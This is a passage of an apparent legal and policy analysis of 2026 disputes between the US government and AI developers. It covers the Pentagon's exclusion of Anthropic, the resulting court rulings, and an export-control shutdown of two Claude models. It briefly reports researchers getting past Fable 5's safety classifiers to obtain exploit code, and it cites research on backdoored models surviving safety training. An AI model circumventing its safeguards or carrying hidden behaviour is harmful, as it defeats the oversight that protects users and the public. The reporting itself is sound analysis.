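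Joint resistance and joint concession are both stable, because a firm that switches alone raises its own cost, from 1 to 3 if both were resisting and from 3 to 10 if both were conceding. Both firms would prefer joint resistance, but neither can bring it about alone. Coordination is harder in larger groups. If four firms must all resist and they decide independently, resisting lowers a firm's expected cost only if it is at least about 92 percent confident that each of the other three will resist.

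The law firms fit this model only loosely. They did not split the way identical firms would, and quick court orders made resisting alone much less risky than it might have been. But there was visible pressure on both sides to do what other firms did. Kirkland reportedly wanted many more firms to settle (Above the Law, *Not Content To Sell Out Their Own Principles*, 2025), which makes sense if a firm that concedes looks worse when its rivals fight and win. More than 500 firms signed a brief for Perkins Coie in April 2025, though few of the largest did. Brown's *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* (2026) describes a flood of supporting briefs from law firms, academics and bar associations by the time of the appeal. Much of this support came after the four firms had won, when giving it was safer.

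### Why frontier developers would find it harder

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, which should help them coordinate. They can watch each other closely, and a government that wants the best models cannot easily replace them all at once. But they compete for the same government contracts, so each gains when the government excludes a rival. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its contract terms in 2026, other developers could compete for the work.

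Suppose in the example that a firm which concedes while its rival resists also wins business worth *g* from the rival. Its loss in that case is then 3 − *g*, and resisting is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/(9 − *g*). With a gain of 1, the firm must be more than 87.5 percent sure that its rival will resist. With a gain above 2, taking the rival's business is better than resisting alongside it, so conceding is the better choice whatever the rival does, and joint resistance is no longer stable.

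Law firms were also tempted to profit from a rival's exclusion, as Karp's complaint suggests, but a targeted firm's clients could spread among dozens of competitors. When the government drops a frontier developer, two or three rivals may share all the business it loses. But a developer that profits this way also helps to establish a power that the government may later use on it, as Tories learned under James II. Companies racing to release the next model may not plan far enough ahead to give this risk much weight. They may worry more about their staff, because AI researchers are scarce and can change employers easily, so a developer that gives in could lose people it needs.

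### What could change the numbers

The simplest step is for each developer to publish its terms for government customers before any dispute begins. Rivals, staff and investors can then see when a company gives way, and the government has to demand any change more openly. Outsiders had no such terms to judge the law firms against, because the firms' deals were almost entirely unwritten.

A conditional commitment would do more. A developer could promise to challenge a specified abuse in court if, say, three of the five largest companies make the same promise. If too few join, nobody has to act, so a developer can sign without risking having to fight alone. The commitment is credible only if breaking it harms the developer, for example by letting customers cancel their contracts.

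Trade associations can sue without making any one member the obvious target, as the American Bar Association has done for lawyers. The Justice Department has responded by asking a judge to disqualify Susman Godfrey from representing the association, arguing that the firm's lawyers may have to be witnesses, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*. An association may also stay silent if its largest members gain from the exclusion.

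Insurance directly reduces what a firm loses by resisting alone. If a fund covered 6 of the 10 that a lone resister loses, the firm would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would join. Commercial insurers would probably charge a great deal to cover retaliation by a company's own government, so developers might have to build the fund themselves. This would also help by making rivals pay part of the loss they hoped to profit from.

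Antitrust law limits several of these ideas because it forbids competitors to agree on how they will compete. In 1983 about a hundred Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, although the lawyers said they were defending their clients' constitutional rights. In 1978 the Court had rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Both rulings would count against an agreement among AI developers to sell to the Pentagon only on shared safety terms.

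Competitors can legally lobby the government, sue it and file briefs together, and each can independently choose the same terms as the others. The safest joint promise for developers is therefore to go to court together, and the riskiest is to withhold their products together. An insurance fund that paid legal costs would be safer than one that paid companies for refusing to sell, because the second might look like a way of enforcing a boycott.

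The Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce antitrust law, both now answer to the president. In 2025 the FTC made the advertising group Omnicom promise, as a condition of a merger, not to coordinate boycotts of publishers over their political views. The FTC relied on the ordinary antitrust principle that advertisers should compete, but a hostile government could use the same reasoning to investigate AI developers for planning together to resist the government. Congress could remove much of this risk by exempting narrow agreements about legal defence from antitrust law.

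### When firms ought to give way

Weingast's model applies equally to a ruler's tyrannical and sensible demands. If a regulator orders companies to withhold a dangerous AI model, the public is better off when they obey, but a pact that makes resistance easier also makes it easier to resist this order. Elected governments may already find private companies with enormous resources too hard to control.

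This objection has some historical support. In 1935 a committee of 58 prominent lawyers, working with the business-backed American Liberty League, declared the new National Labor Relations Act unconstitutional. Many employers, well coordinated and confident of their legal position, then ignored the law until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937, so workers lost nearly two years of protection.

The best basis for any joint commitment is how the government acts rather than what it wants. Developers could promise to fight penalties that single out one company without a hearing or punish it for going to court, and to obey rules that apply to everyone until a judge suspends them. Under that standard, law firms would have resisted Trump's orders together, and the employers of 1935 would have obeyed the labour law while they challenged it.

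Government contracts are harder for a joint commitment to cover, because no company has a right to sell to the government. An administration that dislikes a supplier's terms can lawfully buy elsewhere, and the supplier's rivals do nothing wrong by bidding. The law firm orders went well beyond that by pressuring the firms' private clients. A joint commitment could accept the government's freedom to choose its own suppliers but oppose any attempt to make a company's other customers leave.

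## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over contract terms

In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and tried to make the company's private customers leave. The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. By autumn Anthropic had won in one federal court and lost in another, and it was still shut out of Pentagon work.

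### How a use restriction works

A developer can build limits into a model by training it to refuse certain requests or by adding software that blocks them. It can also write limits into the contract and rely on the customer to comply. Built-in limits work automatically, but someone has to notice a breach of contract and act on it.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic relied on the contract alone to enforce its two bans on military uses of Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic also could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not change a model or switch it off once the department had installed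 it.

If the military had broken either ban, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a journalist or a whistleblower. Even then, a company that sues the US government for breach of contract can usually win money but not a court order to end the breach. Anthropic's main leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model.

For two years the department accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But that autumn, while discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on a new department-wide platform, the department asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

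Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the banned weapons uses, given the harm a mistake could cause.

"All lawful uses" is close to a neutral standard under a law-abiding executive. But the government's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and many military and intelligence programmes never come before a judge. A contractual ban can also cover conduct that no law forbids.

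### From negotiation to exclusion

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's negotiations with Under Secretary Emil Michael stayed polite in private, but the two sides argued in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

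One incident made the department more suspicious of Anthropic. On 3 January US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood, and Amodei told officials before the department imposed any penalty that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

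Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

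On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order would bar a company that used Claude in a customer service chatbot from selling anything to the army.

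Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, one business day after the posts, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

### Two statutes and two courts

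Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Both let the government exclude a technology supplier after a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but differences between them decided the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of any agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
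| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Systems covered | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Advance notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, unless the agency finds an urgent need to act first |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
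| Result for Anthropic | Lin annulled the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to file two cases. On 9 March, it petitioned that court over the designation under the 2018 law and filed a suit in California, before Lin, challenging the designation under the 2011 law and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted.

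This arrangement favoured the government. It could keep Anthropic out of Pentagon work by winning either case, whereas Anthropic had to win both.

### An injunction in California and a refusal in Washington

On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's commercial ban and the designation under the 2011 law. In her ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company. The designation was meant mainly for foreign intelligence agencies, terrorists and other hostile actors. Lin called Trump's order "a permanent debarment", imposed without a hearing before or after, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*.

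The injunction was fairly narrow. It did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could switch to another supplier by any lawful route. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order, and Lin later noted that the government had complied for more than five months.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case, though they agreed to hear it quickly. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order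 "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

From then on, Anthropic could again sell to civilian agencies, and military contractors could do business with it outside their Pentagon work. The Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors did for it.

### The August judgment for Anthropic

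Lin made her ruling final on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed them anyway.

Most of her evidence came from the government's own statements. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that a manageable negotiation had become an unacceptable threat, partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

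Government lawyers replied that the refusal to accept the contract term would have been enough by itself. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk. The government had also said in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the department's terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

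The timing partly supports the government, because Hegseth tied his ultimatum of 24 February to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the press had already begun covering the quarrel, which helps Anthropic's case. An official who sincerely feared sabotage would also be unlikely to offer to drop the matter if Anthropic signed, or to threaten to force the company to keep supplying the military.

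Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, when it passed the 2011 law, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". An essay in Lawfare makes the same argument from the law's history. Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks through malware on a USB drive.

By then, the government had changed its account of the danger. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. By the summer, government lawyers no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach a model once the military had installed it, and they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining concern was whether the department could trust the company.

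Lin also found procedural failures. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, though Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the memo's mistakes about how its models work.

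The commercial ban fared worst. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic. But he never withdrew the order, and his lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the department could enforce such a ban without a legal basis by quietly declining to renew the contracts of companies that ignored it. Such an order can therefore deter customers even if they know it is unlawful.

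The government won on a few points. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. She also stressed that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

Lin's judgment left the Pentagon's label in place because she had no authority over the designation under the 2018 law. The government was not defying a court. It had issued both designations in March, before any judge had ruled, and it obeyed the only injunction Lin had issued before her judgment.

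### The September ruling for the government

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Trump had appointed both judges.

Katsas relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. He held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The court accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

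Lin had interpreted one of these refusals differently. It happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The two courts also disagreed about future models. Lin thought the risk was manageable because the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. Katsas replied that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it will always need another version that Anthropic has trained. His concern has some technical support, since Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can give a model a hidden behaviour that standard safety training fails to remove. But this applies to every developer's models, so it is a better reason for careful testing than for excluding one company.

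Anthropic also complained that it had received no hearing before the designation. The majority held that the need to act quickly justified giving one afterwards. It added that any breach of the law's notice rule did no harm, because the department later considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them in June. On this reasoning, an agency can penalise a supplier first and correct the procedural error later by having the same official reconsider, by which time the supplier's customers may have left.

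The free speech claim failed too. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The majority was reviewing only one designation, while Lin was also judging Trump's order and the commercial ban, which were much harder to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, the law did not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the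 majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a narrower purpose.

The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their statutory rulings are compatible, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Their rulings on free speech and the right to a hearing are much harder to reconcile, because both courts applied the same Constitution to many of the same facts.

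On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

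### The government's case

The government mainly argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps some control over lawful operations, because commanders have to know before an operation starts that their equipment will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. If officers had to make such a call during an attack, people could die because of the delay.

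There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president and the Congress that writes the laws limiting the military, but they have no such say over Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. People who approve of Anthropic's two bans might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let its model help defend an ally.

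The department also had a practical reason to do more than end its own contract. Other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so the department would still have depended on Anthropic through them. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem. Katsas thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to a slow review of every use.

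These arguments make a strong case for dropping Anthropic, and the company never disputed the department's right to do so. They also give some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. They do not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor's civilian business should have no dealings with Anthropic.

The government's later conduct weakens its claim about trust. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new cybersecurity model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The agency is part of the Defense Department and does some of the government's most sensitive work, which makes it harder to argue that a tool for finding software flaws needs less trust than one that helps plan attacks.

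### Rivals, trade groups and Anthropic's losses

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The public record in Anthropic's lawsuit contains little about the deal's terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked days later. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so OpenAI's probably contains it, with any further limits built into the technology.

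Unlike Anthropic's clauses, built-in limits work even if the customer ignores the contract. But they are more exposed legally if the September ruling stands, because software that refuses a lawful military request denies a product's function in just the way that worried Katsas. A later defense secretary who fell out with OpenAI could cite its safety layer as a supply chain risk.

No rival frontier developer filed a brief for Anthropic in its own name in the D.C. Circuit, which fits the coordination model's prediction for companies that can take a target's business. However, employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, and 38 people in the industry told Lin that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly.

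Trade associations gave rivals a less conspicuous way to object. Four of them, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, filed a joint brief in Washington. Associations of government contractors told Lin that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and lacked clear guidance on products that already contained Anthropic's work. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the precedent troubling and said it left contractors more uncertain. The groups were protecting their members' sales, but their opposition is more telling because some members stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

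Anthropic's actual losses are hard to establish. The company estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Lin blocked the broadest penalties within four weeks. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. One partner, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

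Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. Still, the growth suggests that a developer with mostly private customers can survive exclusion from the Pentagon if a court quickly protects the rest of its business.

The September ruling could still cause Anthropic to lose customers whom the remaining designation does not cover. A contractor can lawfully use Claude for civilian work, but keeping that work separate from its military work takes effort, and a mistake could be expensive. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law firms that Trump targeted in 2025 faced a similar problem with clients who held government contracts.

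### What a contract can do when the customer is the state

Anthropic's clauses let it refuse the department's ultimatum without a court's help, and it never agreed to "all lawful uses". The refusal also made it public that the Pentagon was removing such limits from its contracts, which few people outside the department would otherwise have known.

If a company refuses, the department can still pursue the surveillance or the weapons by buying another company's model or running an open-weight one, which anybody can download. A use restriction protects the public only if every supplier with a good enough model insists on it, or if the remaining models are too weak for the job. The second condition becomes less likely each year as models improve.

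A contract restriction is also much weaker once the military has the model, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. A contract could require the department to keep records of use and show them to an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from within. But the president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. Reports to congressional committees would be safer if the department supplied honest records.

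The clauses did only moderately well on the punishment test. Anthropic kept its terms, most of its business and its ability to sue, but lost its Pentagon work and some customers. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would probably have had to give in by 27 February. The government can also apply pressure in other ways, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June.

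The defiance test mattered less here because officials obeyed Lin's injunction. They could exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon without disobeying it. When Congress has given an agency several overlapping powers, a company can win a clear judgment against one of them and still be in nearly the same position.

A developer could answer the government's best argument by promising never to alter a model after delivery, to support it for a fixed period, and to help the government switch suppliers. Commanders could then count on the model for the length of an operation. Much of this would be easy for Anthropic to promise, because it could not alter installed models anyway and had already offered to help with a transition. Promising support would be harder, since the developer would have to keep serving a customer it believed was breaking the contract. Even these promises might not satisfy the D.C.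 Circuit majority, which worried about the training of each new version.

Congress could also write the two bans into law. They would then apply to every supplier, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would no longer cover the banned ones. Officials could still break the law or interpret it so that it didn't apply, as they could with a contract, but a developer that refused to help would be defending an act of Congress rather than its own terms of service.

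## The June 2026 export order and licensing of AI models

The Pentagon could decide only whether the government and its contractors used Anthropic's models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a stronger power that also reached the company's private customers. It required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide in response. Many people who worry about AI want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. The Commerce Department used that kind of power by private letter, with no published standard and almost no prospect of review in court.

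### The argument for licences

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early case for licensing AI models. They argued that governments could not rely on punishing harm after it happened, because a model's dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and copies can spread beyond anyone's control. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and enforcement powers that might include licences for the most capable models.

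Such a licensing system works as intended only if the licensing office decides on safety alone. Anderljung and colleagues worried that regulators might lack expertise or come under the influence of the companies they oversaw. But a government could also use its licensing power to reward friends, punish critics or raise money.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation and that the executive should almost never create one alone. But it listed export controls among the existing powers that could do part of what a licensing system would do.

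In 2025, permission to export chips had already depended on something besides safety. That April the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier controls, but officials feared it could end up in Chinese supercomputers. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. President Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20 percent. Officials argued that the H20 was well behind the best American chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

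That is a reasonable argument for granting the licences, but it does not explain the charge. If the chips endanger the country, a payment does not make them safer. Critics also doubted that the deal was legal, because the export statute forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the two companies with the clearest right to sue had agreed to pay. An AI developer that needed permission to release a model might accept a similar deal, and what it gave in return could be harder to see than a share of revenue.

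### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it was a scaled-back version of the order he abandoned in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

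Under the order, agencies had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The government would help choose those partners.

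The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore broke no term of the order when it imposed a licence requirement under export law ten days later. A third clause denies anyone the right to enforce the order in court.

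Days after Trump signed it, officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. This made it harder for outsiders to judge the dispute that followed.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being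 diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The rule applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane lawyers who represented one of Anthropic's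 customers. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

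By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. He reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring them and offered no hearing or appeal. A company in that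 position has good reason to avoid disputes with the government over other matters.

### OpenAI's limited release

By late June, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI gave about 20 companies access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July and OpenAI released the model the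 next day.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its newest products within hours of receiving a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026).

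In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration has good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train a model to pass tests they had seen. But it could publish how long a review lasts, who decides and how to object without revealing any test questions.

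### A private letter under export law

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had fairly regularly used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This letter, which covered every foreigner in the world, was unprecedented.

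According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation is an odd legal basis for the order, because it applies to a short list of countries and the order also covered Canadians.

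It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but never gets the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

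The government has two possible arguments that giving foreigners access to a model exports controlled technology. The first, suggested in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. The second is that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the second argument by comparing models with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that treating access to a model as a release of its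 technology is "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### What a court could review

A developer with good arguments against such a letter would have trouble getting a judge to consider them. Such challenges usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts the department's work under the export statute from that act's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. The two exceptions concern penalties, so they would mainly help a company that had already disobeyed.

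The remaining claim is that the department acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers. Such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier description of them as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football. A Chinese textile company had sued after the department put it on an export blacklist over forced labour. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, held that the department must have violated a "clear and mandatory" limit set by Congress, not just misinterpreted the statute. He also held that judges must defer to the department further because the subject is national security.

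That test would have been particularly hard for Anthropic to meet. Its best arguments about the meaning of "release" and the list of countries rest largely on the department's own regulations, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that breaking a regulation can ever be ultra vires. An argument about missing procedure might have done better, because a duty that Congress wrote into the statute is more likely to count as a clear limit. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute's emerging technology provision. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that such letters did not require one.

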